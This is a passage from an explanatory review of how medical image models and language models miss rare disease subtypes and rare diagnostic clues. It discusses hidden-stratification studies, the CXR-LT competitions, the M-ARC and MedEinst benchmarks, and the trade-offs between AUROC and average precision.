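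A successful refit also needs a control, because a feature can be readable from a network that never learned it. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A suitable control is the pretrained model before the hospital adapted it, or the same network trained without the feature. The engineer should also compare sensitivity before and after refitting at the same false-alarm rate, to rule out a mere change of threshold.

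A failed refit is weaker evidence, because the network may mix the feature with another in the same neurons, or the refitting data may be as imbalanced as the training data. Sometimes a balanced set can't be built. In the earlier example of a skin sign that competes with a blood result, no B patient has a normal blood result. Even if a hospital finds some who do, there may be too few for a clear answer. If a refitted network is right about 24 of 30 such patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 63% to 90%, and the control's accuracy may well fall within that range.

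## How large is the effect in medical image models?

Experiments on artificial data can explain why a network neglects something rare, but they can't measure how many patients a hospital's model would miss as a result. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) looked for such failures in X-ray models. A radiologist sorted the cases into subtypes, and the researchers compared each model's performance on a subtype with its overall performance. They expected models to do worse on subtypes that had few cases, unreliable labels or signs that are hard to see, or that lacked a shortcut present in the other cases.

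### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, so the radiologist labeled the drains in the whole test set.

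About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUROC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged half of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, the network missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of the cases without.

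The untreated cases matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a drain means that a doctor has already found the condition and is treating it. The overall score of 0.87 therefore mostly reflects performance on patients who no longer need the model. A hospital that bought the model because of that score would get much worse performance on patients who still need it.

The study's positive predictive values, 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, are hard to compare because they depend on prevalence, and pneumothorax is probably far more common among patients with drains. The three AUROCs also don't quite fit the reported 80% drain share. If the researchers used the same negative X-rays throughout, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of the other two, which is 0.91, not the reported 0.87. A drain share of about 60% would give 0.87. With either share, the AUROC is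 much higher for cases with a drain (0.94) than for those without (0.77).

The comparison shows that the network performed worse on pneumothoraces without a drain, but not that it used the drain as a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are so subtle that radiologists commonly miss them, so a network that ignored drains might also do worse on them. Removing the drain from an image and checking whether the score falls would test for the shortcut directly.

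The prostate tissue experiment by Pohjonen and colleagues is better evidence of reliance, because networks trained with and without misleading squares were tested on the same images. But the squares were artificial, and the researchers chose how strongly the squares were associated with benign tissue.

A later study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), found no such weakness in a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. The model's AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain, of whom 65 had a pneumothorax. Performance was lowest, at 0.968, for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup in the study without its own label in training. Seah and colleagues think the detailed labels helped, but they didn't train a model without those labels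 for comparison, and they concede that the model's high general accuracy might also explain the result. The company that sells the model funded the study and employs most of its authors, although Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, declared no financial interest. The result still suggests that not every pneumothorax model fails on untreated patients.

### Hip fractures and metal hardware

The hip fracture model in the 2020 study had an AUROC of 0.994, and at its usual threshold it found 98.1% of fractures. The table gives the results by location and by appearance.

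| Type of fracture | Number | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Pertrochanteric (through the bony bumps below the neck of the thigh bone) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subcapital (just below the head of the bone) | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric (below the bumps) | 29 | 95.7% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

The lower figures for cervical and subtle fractures were statistically significant. The model found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, a higher proportion than for cervical fractures, which were almost three times as common. Subtrochanteric fractures were only 5% of all fractures, so they would have had the lowest detection rate of any location if rarity alone determined performance. However, there were only 29 cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%, so this is weak evidence that rarity did not reduce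 detection. The result for subtle fractures can't show whether rarity lowered detection, because they were also hard to see.

The AUROCs for these subtypes did not differ significantly from the overall AUROC. At a threshold that wrongly flags half of the X-rays without a fracture, the model found every cervical fracture and 95% of the subtle ones. It had learned to detect most of these fractures but gave some of them scores just below the usual threshold. A lower threshold would catch many of those but also produce more false alarms.

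A network can detect a less common feature better than a more common one. The clearest example is a network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on 13,942 cases from MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. The network was best at detecting metal hardware, such as plates and screws, which had a prevalence of 11%. Its AUROC was 0.98 for hardware, compared with 0.91 overall. For degenerative joint disease, the most common abnormality with a prevalence of 43%, the AUROC was only 0.76.

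Metal is much brighter on an X-ray than anything else, while worn joints can look nearly normal. The labels for joint disease were also poor. Radiologists often leave routine wear out of their reports, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the network was trained to treat the other 40% as normal. Poor labels can't fully explain the differences in detection, because the network detected hardware better than fractures even though the hardware labels were less accurate. The researchers doubt that missing joint disease would harm patients, since the condition is rarely urgent.

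### What rarity does alone

The subtypes in the X-ray comparisons differ in how they look and how well people label them, as well as in how rare they are. To isolate the effect of rarity, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subtypes of equal size. They trained a network to recognize only the broad classes, then repeated the training after removing three quarters of one subtype's pictures or giving a quarter of them wrong labels.

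| Training data | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Three quarters of the subtype removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| A quarter of the subtype's labels wrong | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

Making the subtypes rarer in training reduced accuracy by 14 points on dolphins and 19 on mountains, while accuracy on the broad classes containing them fell by 4 and 5 points. Dolphins were still a fifth of the marine mammals in the test set. In a hospital, the test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a rare subtype is rare in both. If dolphins had made up about 6% of their class in the test set, as they did in training, their 14-point drop would have lowered the class's accuracy by less than one point.

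This is good causal evidence, although it covers only two subtypes, and removing pictures reduces both a subtype's share of the data and its number of pictures. In the unchanged data, some subtypes did more than 30 points worse than their class, even with equal numbers of pictures. When the researchers divided each class into random groups instead, the variance between groups was 66% lower on average, so chance explains only part of the spread.

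Rarity alone can therefore substantially reduce accuracy on a subtype, but a sign's visibility can easily matter more. A network needs more examples to learn a faint sign, so rarity does more harm when the sign is subtle, and wrong labels further reduce the number of useful examples. If a shortcut is available, the network can also get most of the common cases right without learning the sign at all. Untreated pneumothoraces are less common than treated ones, have a subtle sign and lack a likely shortcut. Their deficit was much larger than that of the cervical hip fractures, even though they were not very rare, at a fifth of the pneumothoraces.

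### Common and rare findings in recent competitions

Newer models use better networks and methods designed for imbalanced data. The CXR-LT competitions test them on chest X-rays with many uncommon findings. The organisers rank the teams by average precision, averaged over all findings. For each finding, they sort the test images by the model's score, from highest to lowest. At each image that has the finding, they calculate the share of images up to that point that have it, and then they average these shares.

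*CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the 2024 competition scored 0.567 for findings in more than 10% of the training images, 0.263 for those in 1% to 10%, and 0.136 for those in under 1%. Part of this decline is expected because a random ordering scores about as much as the finding's prevalence, which is more than 0.10 in the first group and less than 0.01 in the last. The winner's 0.136 was more than 13 times the chance level, but a doctor who looked through the images the model ranked highest for a rare finding would still see many false alarms.

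The organisers of the 2026 competition provided 142,928 training X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels taken from radiologists' written reports. Radiologists reviewed the labels of the 1,400 X-rays in the test set for the 30 known findings. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an average precision of 0.585 and an AUROC of 0.926 for the winner. The table leaves out normal X-rays, which the competition counts as one of the 30 findings. Comparing the group averages with the individual scores shows how many findings each group contains.

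| Frequency of the finding | Number of findings | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 3 | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.695 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.424 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.435 |
| Under 0.1% | 6 | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.381 |

Dong and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that performance consistently decreases as findings become rarer. Scores were much higher for the three most common findings than for the next group. Between the two middle groups, however, the winner's score fell by only 0.016 and the third team's rose, even though the chance level is roughly ten times lower in the rarer group.

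The winner's 0.826 for the rarest findings is also less impressive than it looks, because each of these findings has a frequency below 0.1%, and a test set of 1,400 images would contain about one case of each. If only one image has a finding, the average precision is 1 when the model ranks that image first and 0.167 when it ranks it sixth. For hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), the winner scored 1.000 and the second team 0.013. The six rarest findings account for nearly all of the winner's lead over the second team, so a few images may have decided the competition.

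In the 0.1% to 1% group, the winner scored 0.931 for central venous catheters and 0.899 for sternotomy, an operation that usually leaves metal wires in the breastbone. It scored 0.155 for bronchiectasis (widened airways) and 0.129 for masses, which can be cancer. These differences are far larger than the gaps between neighbouring groups among the first three in the table. As with MURA, the models did best on objects that stand out.

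A model could rank highly and still miss most cases of a finding. With a fixed threshold, the winner found on average 30% of the cases of a finding, while the third-placed team found 51% but had more false alarms. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, also varied widely, and several models with a high AUROC were poorly calibrated. The reported figures combine all findings, so it is unclear whether the probabilities for rare ones were worse.

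### Findings without training labels

In a second task, the teams had to recognise six findings, including goitre, scoliosis and dead lung tissue (infarction), without using any labelled examples of them. All three leading teams used vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. These models can compare an X-ray with a written description of a finding, so they don't need labelled examples of it.

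The winner's average precision was 0.432, and the other two teams scored 0.311 and 0.224. Chance was about 0.17, because every test image had at least one of the six findings. The winner did well on goitre (0.617) but badly on infarction (0.023), which appeared in only three of the 384 test images. At the fixed threshold, the winner found only 10% of cases. The best score in the 2024 version of this task was 0.129, but that test used different findings at their usual low frequencies, so the rise to 0.432 doesn't measure progress.

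These results indicate that a good vision-language model can give some useful information about a finding without labelled examples, but they don't establish that such models improve the recognition of known rare findings. The winning team's paper, *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), describes a separate method for the known findings, designed to deal with imbalance. The full report by Dong and colleagues lists image networks, without a language model, for all six leading teams in that task. By contrast, the organisers' shorter report, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), suggested that the winner succeeded in both tasks because of a vision-language model.

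The organisers also tested the second task on 79 X-rays from a research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. All three teams had a higher average precision there, with the winner's rising from 0.436 on the Spanish images to 0.514, but the AUROC fell for two of the teams. The higher average precision is poor evidence that the models transfer well between hospitals. Radiologists had kept only images in which they could confirm a finding, which probably made the cases clearer. The mix of findings was also different, with scoliosis in 35% of the American images and 80% of the Spanish ones. There was no test at a second hospital for the 30 known findings.

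### Mammograms and skin lesions

Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a network to distinguish areas of a mammogram that radiologists had marked for follow-up from areas of normal tissue. On 13,390 test areas, it found 92.7% of the marked ones. It found 94.9% of those with masses, 93.9% with calcifications and 93.7% with asymmetries, but only 81.0% with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without a visible mass.

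The network missed 19% of architectural distortions and 7% of marked areas overall. After adjustment for breast density, age, race, biopsy result and other findings, the odds of a miss were still 2.6 times as high with architectural distortion as without it. The paper's abstract gives a risk ratio of only 1.04, which is hard to reconcile with those miss rates.

Distortion was the rarest of the four types in the test set, but it is also the least distinct, and Woo and colleagues could not calculate how often each type occurred in training. Their results therefore show that the network performed worse on distortions, but not that rarity was the cause or that the network relied on a more frequent pattern. Cancers were much rarer than distortions, yet the network found 93.8% of them, close to its rate for all marked areas. The network had learned to recognise the areas radiologists mark, and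 cancers may not look very different from the other marked areas.

*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI for cancer pathology, warns that a model can have a high overall AUROC and still systematically miss rare or aggressive variants.

In the skin lesion study by Le and colleagues, the network before refitting recognised only 64% of malignant lesions, the rare class, compared with 94% of benign ones. Pasting the coloured patches that appeared with benign lesions in training into malignant images barely changed the share of malignant lesions it recognised. If the network had relied heavily on the patches, it should have missed more cancers. These figures are therefore no evidence that the patches caused the low sensitivity, unless the pasted patches looked too different from real ones for the network to treat them alike.

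## Do language models favour the common diagnosis over the rare clue?

Language models learn from text, so their training reflects how often people write about a disease, which may differ from how often patients have it. How often texts mention a symptom with a disease may also differ from how often patients have both. A model may learn too little about a disease that few documents mention, or it may learn enough but still assign the disease too low a probability.

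### Facts that few documents mention

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how much models learn about rare subjects, using general-knowledge questions such as where the poet Dante was born. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

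People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also picked questions of every frequency, deleted all of their relevant documents (about 30% of the training text) and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate than the original on questions that had many documents before the deletion, but only slightly less accurate on those that had few, because the original already did badly on them. This is good evidence that the number of documents affects what a model learns.

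More recent models know far more rare facts, but they still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model usually answered each of four questions about it without the passage. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, on facts from the least and most viewed pages.

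| Gemini 3 Pro | Least viewed fifth of pages | Most viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after step-by-step reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. The difference between rare and popular facts is more informative because both had to meet the same standard. It suggests that a model can store a rare fact but fail to use it, like the networks that detected a feature but gave it little weight in their last layer.

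Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, from August 2025, recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when it reversed that order. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. This could matter in medicine, because textbooks usually go from a disease to its signs, while a doctor has to go from signs to a disease. Reversing the order did not make multiple-choice questions harder, so a multiple-choice exam could hide the problem. But the study tested general facts, and recall of medical facts may differ.

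### Text frequency and disease prevalence

A model that learns base rates from text may get them wrong. Suppose it gives the clue in the 10,000-patient example the right weight. If disease B appears ten times too rarely in its training text, the model starts from a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, and the clue raises this to 33% instead of 83%. If B appears ten times too often, the model starts from 10% and ends at 98%. Either error is possible. Doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, so the medical literature may well make some rare diseases look more common than they are.

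Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, compared text with official statistics for groups of patients rather than for whole diseases. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases occur near words for ethnic groups in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Words for White people appeared most often for 87 of the diseases. For the 15 diseases with suitable US statistics, Indigenous people often had the highest disease rate.

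The researchers then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups for each disease. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between the models' rankings and the real ones was close to zero for models trained only on The Pile, and never exceeded 0.33 for other models of the time, including Llama 3 and Mistral.

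These results are weaker evidence of wrong base rates than they seem. The official figures are rates per person, while the example sentence is about which group makes up most of the patients. White Americans can be the majority of patients with a disease even if another group has a higher rate, because there are more of them. The counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells", because the researchers could not filter these out at that scale. And since the study compares groups within each disease, it can't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates how common a rare disease is. Text frequency is a plausible source of wrong base rates, but how much it affects diagnoses is unclear.

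### Questions with a familiar wrong answer

When a model gives the common diagnosis despite a rare clue, it may not have learned what the clue means. The common diagnosis may also be right, if that disease is still more likely by Bayes' rule given the clue. The model is biased only if it has learned what the clue means and still gives it too little weight. A good test has to rule out the first two explanations.

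*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-ARC, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions. Each question has a cue that suggests a familiar answer and a detail that makes that answer wrong. Choosing the familiar answer is an example of what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which someone fixes on a known solution and overlooks a better one.

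One question from Kim and colleagues describes a lethargic man who takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. He also has an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", and has no brain. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered that the warfarin's effect should be reversed because of a suspected brain haemorrhage. The right answer was to ask for more of the patient's history. Base rates can't justify this mistake, because a man without a brain can't have a brain haemorrhage, however common that is among people on warfarin.

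Lack of knowledge probably does not explain most of the mistakes either, because at least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each question. It does explain some of them. In a question about a child with amputated limbs, o1, another 2024 model, recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead, on the false premise that special cuffs exist for this. Also, 53 of the 100 questions include an option to seek more information. A model that tends not to choose such options would lose marks even if familiar cues had no particular influence on its answers.

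Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), scored 52%. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) scored 50% and o1 scored 48%.

A year later, newer models that reason at length before they answer did better on the same 100 questions (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, scored 75%. The scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast, all from 2025, did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. GPT-5.1 also avoided the forehead mistake. Models without such reasoning still did poorly.

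Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 55% of these and consistently wrong on 25%. This shows that the model can avoid some errors that physicians make, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage because the researchers picked these questions for the physicians' poor performance.

The overall comparison is uncertain too. The reported confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.1, 74% to 76%, mainly reflects how much its answers varied across 15 runs of the same test. With 100 different questions of the same kind, chance alone could move the score by about 8 points in either direction. The physicians' interval runs from 55% to 75%. The results suggest that the best reasoning models of 2025 did about as well as these five physicians, and perhaps better.

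The questions have been public since February 2025, so newer models may have improved partly because they saw them in training. But if that were the main reason, equally recent models without long reasoning should also have improved a lot. The large advantage of the reasoning models suggests that reasoning itself helps.

### Cases in which new evidence changes the diagnosis

Many of the M-ARC questions describe situations that a doctor will never meet. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses more ordinary cases. Its 5,383 pairs of case descriptions cover 49 diseases and are based on DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients. The first description in each pair, the control, has a known diagnosis. In the second, the trap, a language model has replaced the most important evidence for that diagnosis with evidence for a competing one and left nearly everything else unchanged.

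In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the control, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the diagnosis is a clot in the lung.

The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs with the original diagnosis in both cases / pairs with the right diagnosis in the control

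A model can also fail the trap by naming a third disease, which does not count towards this rate. For each model, the table therefore groups the pairs it got right in the control by its answer to the trap. The models date from 2025, and the researchers published the results in January 2026.

| Model | Controls right | Trap: new diagnosis (right) | Trap: original diagnosis (Bias Trap Rate) | Trap: third diagnosis |
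|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 26% | 47% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

The full breakdown gives little support for Chen, Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to overlook contrary evidence. GPT-5 had a higher Bias Trap Rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both found the new diagnosis in 29% of these pairs. They differed in how often they named a third disease. Lingshu-7B had the lowest Bias Trap Rate, mostly because it so often named a third disease.

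However, all of these models did badly on the traps, and a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2% and GPT-5 96.3% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Models that do so well should know that a previous clot in a deep vein makes a clot in the lung more likely. Getting the control right doesn't show that they know this, because the control only tests knowledge of the original disease.

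It is harder to judge whether the models were using base rates soundly. The researchers kept only patients for whom DDXPlus gave the true diagnosis and its closest competitor probabilities less than half a percentage point apart. If those probabilities are right, removing evidence for the true diagnosis and adding evidence for the competitor should make the competitor clearly more likely, and a model that sticks with the original diagnosis would be making a mistake.

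But the near-ties also make the controls a poor test of skill. If two diagnoses are equally likely, even a perfect doctor would choose the recorded one only about half the time. This may be why the best models got only 54% of the controls right. The near-ties also inflate the Bias Trap Rate. Suppose a model always diagnoses a collapsed lung in young men with chest pain. It gets the control right whenever that is the recorded answer, and in those same pairs it fails the trap by giving the same answer. To correct for this, one could use all the pairs and measure how much more often a model names the new diagnosis in the trap than in the control.

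Because of the near-ties, MedEinst tests whether a model sticks with a familiar set of symptoms more than it tests whether the model prefers common diseases. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report high trap rates for lung clots and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions such as flu and anxiety. They suggest that the models learned to link general symptoms with the more common diseases, which may be true, but they didn't count how often training texts mention these diseases.

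GPT-5's written reasoning did not mention the changed evidence in more than 35% of its errors. In the others, it mentioned the evidence but either did not analyse it enough or explained it away. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these categories, though people checked some of them.

An agent that had to list the evidence for and against each candidate disease did somewhat better. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, it diagnosed 55% of the controls correctly, up from 40%. Among the pairs with a correct control, it found the new diagnosis in 36%, up from 29%. Adding a memory of solved cases from the same source raised the first figure to 69% but left the second almost unchanged at 35%. The memory seems to have helped more with typical cases than with cases where the evidence had changed.

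### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was the right answer in 68 of the altered questions. They tested six models on both versions in March and April 2025.

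Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Of the four other models, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the remaining three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

The new version of the questions is harder because the test taker must reject every other option instead of recognising a good one. Doctors might also do worse on it, but none took the test, so it is unclear how much of the drop in scores is specific to language models. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned through the questions would have done equally well on both versions, which seems too strict a standard.

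The study also provides little evidence about rare clues. All the details about the patient stayed the same, and a model could fail simply because it tends to choose a specific answer over "none". But as in the study by Shidara and colleagues, the reasoning models did better when the familiar answer was wrong.

### Why the tests disagree

The better results on M-ARC can't be due only to newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the physicians on M-ARC but badly on MedEinst, where it repeated the original diagnosis in 61% of the pairs whose control it had got right. The design of the tests must also matter.

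The most important difference between M-ARC and MedEinst is probably the strength of the clue. In M-ARC's question about the man without a brain, one detail makes the familiar answer impossible, and a model that reasons step by step can find the contradiction. In the MedEinst example, a previous clot makes a clot in the lung more likely but does not rule out a collapsed lung, which the family history still favours, so the model has to weigh the evidence. M-ARC also shows the right answer among its options, while MedEinst has 49 possible diagnoses. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

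The two tests also use different standards. Physicians got about a third of the M-ARC questions wrong, so a model that does the same has reached human level. MedEinst has no human score. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them, but judging whether a diagnosis fits is easier than finding it. Three of the tested models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also helped select the pairs. A pair was included only if at least two of them agreed that the trap pointed to the new diagnosis. When tested, they found that diagnosis in less than a third of the pairs whose controls they had got right. This looks like another case of models not using knowledge they have, although it is also possible that they approved suggested diagnoses too readily.

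These studies suggest that the best models of 2025 could often reject a familiar answer when a clue ruled it out, but were much less reliable when a clue only made another diagnosis more likely. This may no longer be true, because the newest model in any of these medical tests is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since.

### Rare diseases

None of these tests measures how well language models diagnose rare diseases. MedEinst covers 49 fairly common conditions, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues say that the effect in rare diseases still needs study. M-ARC includes rare situations, but some of them are invented, so a model can't have learned anything about them from medical texts.

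The work on general facts gives some reason to expect that a strong model can list the signs of many rare diseases but will not always name the disease when given a sign. One could test this by asking the model which signs a disease has, then which disease a sign suggests, and then for a diagnosis in a full case. If it answers only the first question correctly, the problem is recall. If it answers the first two correctly but gets the case wrong, it may be giving the sign too little weight.

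A language model that favours the common diagnosis may be using base rates correctly. When a disease is so rare that even a strong clue leaves it unlikely, a model that names the common disease is right about most patients who have the clue. The same model would score zero on a test where every patient has the rare disease. A fair test therefore needs to state how common each disease is among the patients in question, and to include patients who have the clue but not the rare disease.

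## Which performance figures reveal the problem, and which hide it?

Suppose a model detects 98% of patients with the common form of a disease but only 50% of those with a rare subtype, which makes up 5% of cases. Its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%, which looks excellent. Missing every patient with the subtype would only lower it to 93.1%. In a test with 200 diseased patients, chance can move the overall sensitivity by almost three percentage points either way, which is more than the 2.4 points lost because the model detects the subtype less well than the common form.

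### Measures for a rare class

A model that neglects a whole class is easier to notice. For the 10,000-patient example, the table compares a classifier that gives every patient a 1% probability of disease B with one that relies on the clue alone.

| Measure | Ignores the clue | Uses the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 74.9% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
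| Average precision | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of A patients and the share of B patients that the model classifies correctly, so both diseases count equally. It is a macro-average, an average that gives every class the same weight. Macro-averages work less well with many classes. If a model that recognises 30 findings stops recognising one, its macro-average falls by at most about three percentage points. Findings with only one or two test images also add noise, as in the 2026 X-ray competition.

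AUROC compares one B patient with one A patient at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common B is and is a poor guide to the number of false alarms. With 100 B patients and 9,900 A patients, a threshold that catches 90% of B patients and wrongly flags 5% of A patients produces 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, even though the model has a high AUROC. Average precision does reflect the false alarms, because every A patient who ranks above a B patient lowers it.

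### The dispute over average precision

Many researchers therefore recommend average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve that it estimates, whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against this as a general rule. They found 424 publications that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

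Their argument starts from two formulas. Both use the score of each positive case in turn as the threshold and average over the positive cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / F)

FPR is the share of negative cases above the threshold, F is the share of all cases above it, and π is the prevalence. Few cases lie above a high threshold, so dividing by F gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

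Correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking can raise average precision far more than correcting one lower down. If the kth-highest of n positive cases sits directly below a negative case at rank r, swapping the two raises average precision by k/(n × r × (r + 1)). With 100 B patients among 10,000, moving the tenth B patient from 11th to 10th place adds 0.0009. Moving the 90th B patient from 1,001st to 1,000th place adds about a thousandth of that. AUROC rises by 0.000001 in both cases. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that corrections nearer the top always raise the area under the precision-recall curve more. With average precision there can be exceptions if most of the top-ranked cases are negative, but few useful models rank cases like that.

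Average precision gives the least credit for improvements low in the ranking, which is where a model places cases of a subtype it barely recognises. McDermott and colleagues prove a related result for two groups of patients. If the model's probabilities are accurate for the group in which the disease is rarer, and the disease is rare enough there, the correction that raises average precision the most is almost certainly in the other group. An engineer who chooses between models by average precision may therefore pick one that works better for the group in which the disease is more common.

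The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker. In one simulation, disease prevalence was 5% in one group and 1% in the other. A program repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reshufflings of the ranking. When it chose by average precision, the AUROC of the lower-prevalence group fell, and when it chose by AUROC, both groups improved. But each group had only 100 members, so the lower-prevalence group had about one positive case. On four real data sets, the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence.

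McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases do serious harm, as in cancer screening. They recommend the precision-recall measure when false alarms are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. This seems sensible, but AUROC doesn't protect a rare subtype either. It gives every corrected mistake equal weight, so a subtype with 5% of the positive cases gets 5% of the weight.

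### Why a subtype needs its own label

These measures depend only on the model's scores and the class labels. If a patient with the common form of a disease exchanged scores with a patient who has the rare subtype, every measure would stay the same, because both patients have the same class label. The measures therefore cannot show whether a model's misses are spread evenly across subtypes or concentrated in one.

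In an extreme case, a dataset has 9,000 healthy patients and 1,000 with a disease, 50 of whom have a rare subtype. A model that has learned nothing about the subtype ranks the 950 common cases above everyone else and scatters the other 50 at random among the healthy patients. With the best threshold, its accuracy is still 99.5% and its balanced accuracy 97.5%. Its AUROC is 0.975 and its average precision is about 0.96.

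Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subtypes. In the first, experts define the subtypes in advance and label them in the test set. A professional body could agree on the definitions, so that all developers report the same ones. But this method can't reveal a subtype nobody thought of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list outdated.

An expert can instead look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed that many missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. This takes less work because there are few errors to review, and a rare subtype can be much more common among them than in the whole test set. In the opening example, the rare subtype makes up 5% of the cases but 57% of the misses. The expert still has to recognise what the misses have in common, which is difficult if the test set contains only one or two.

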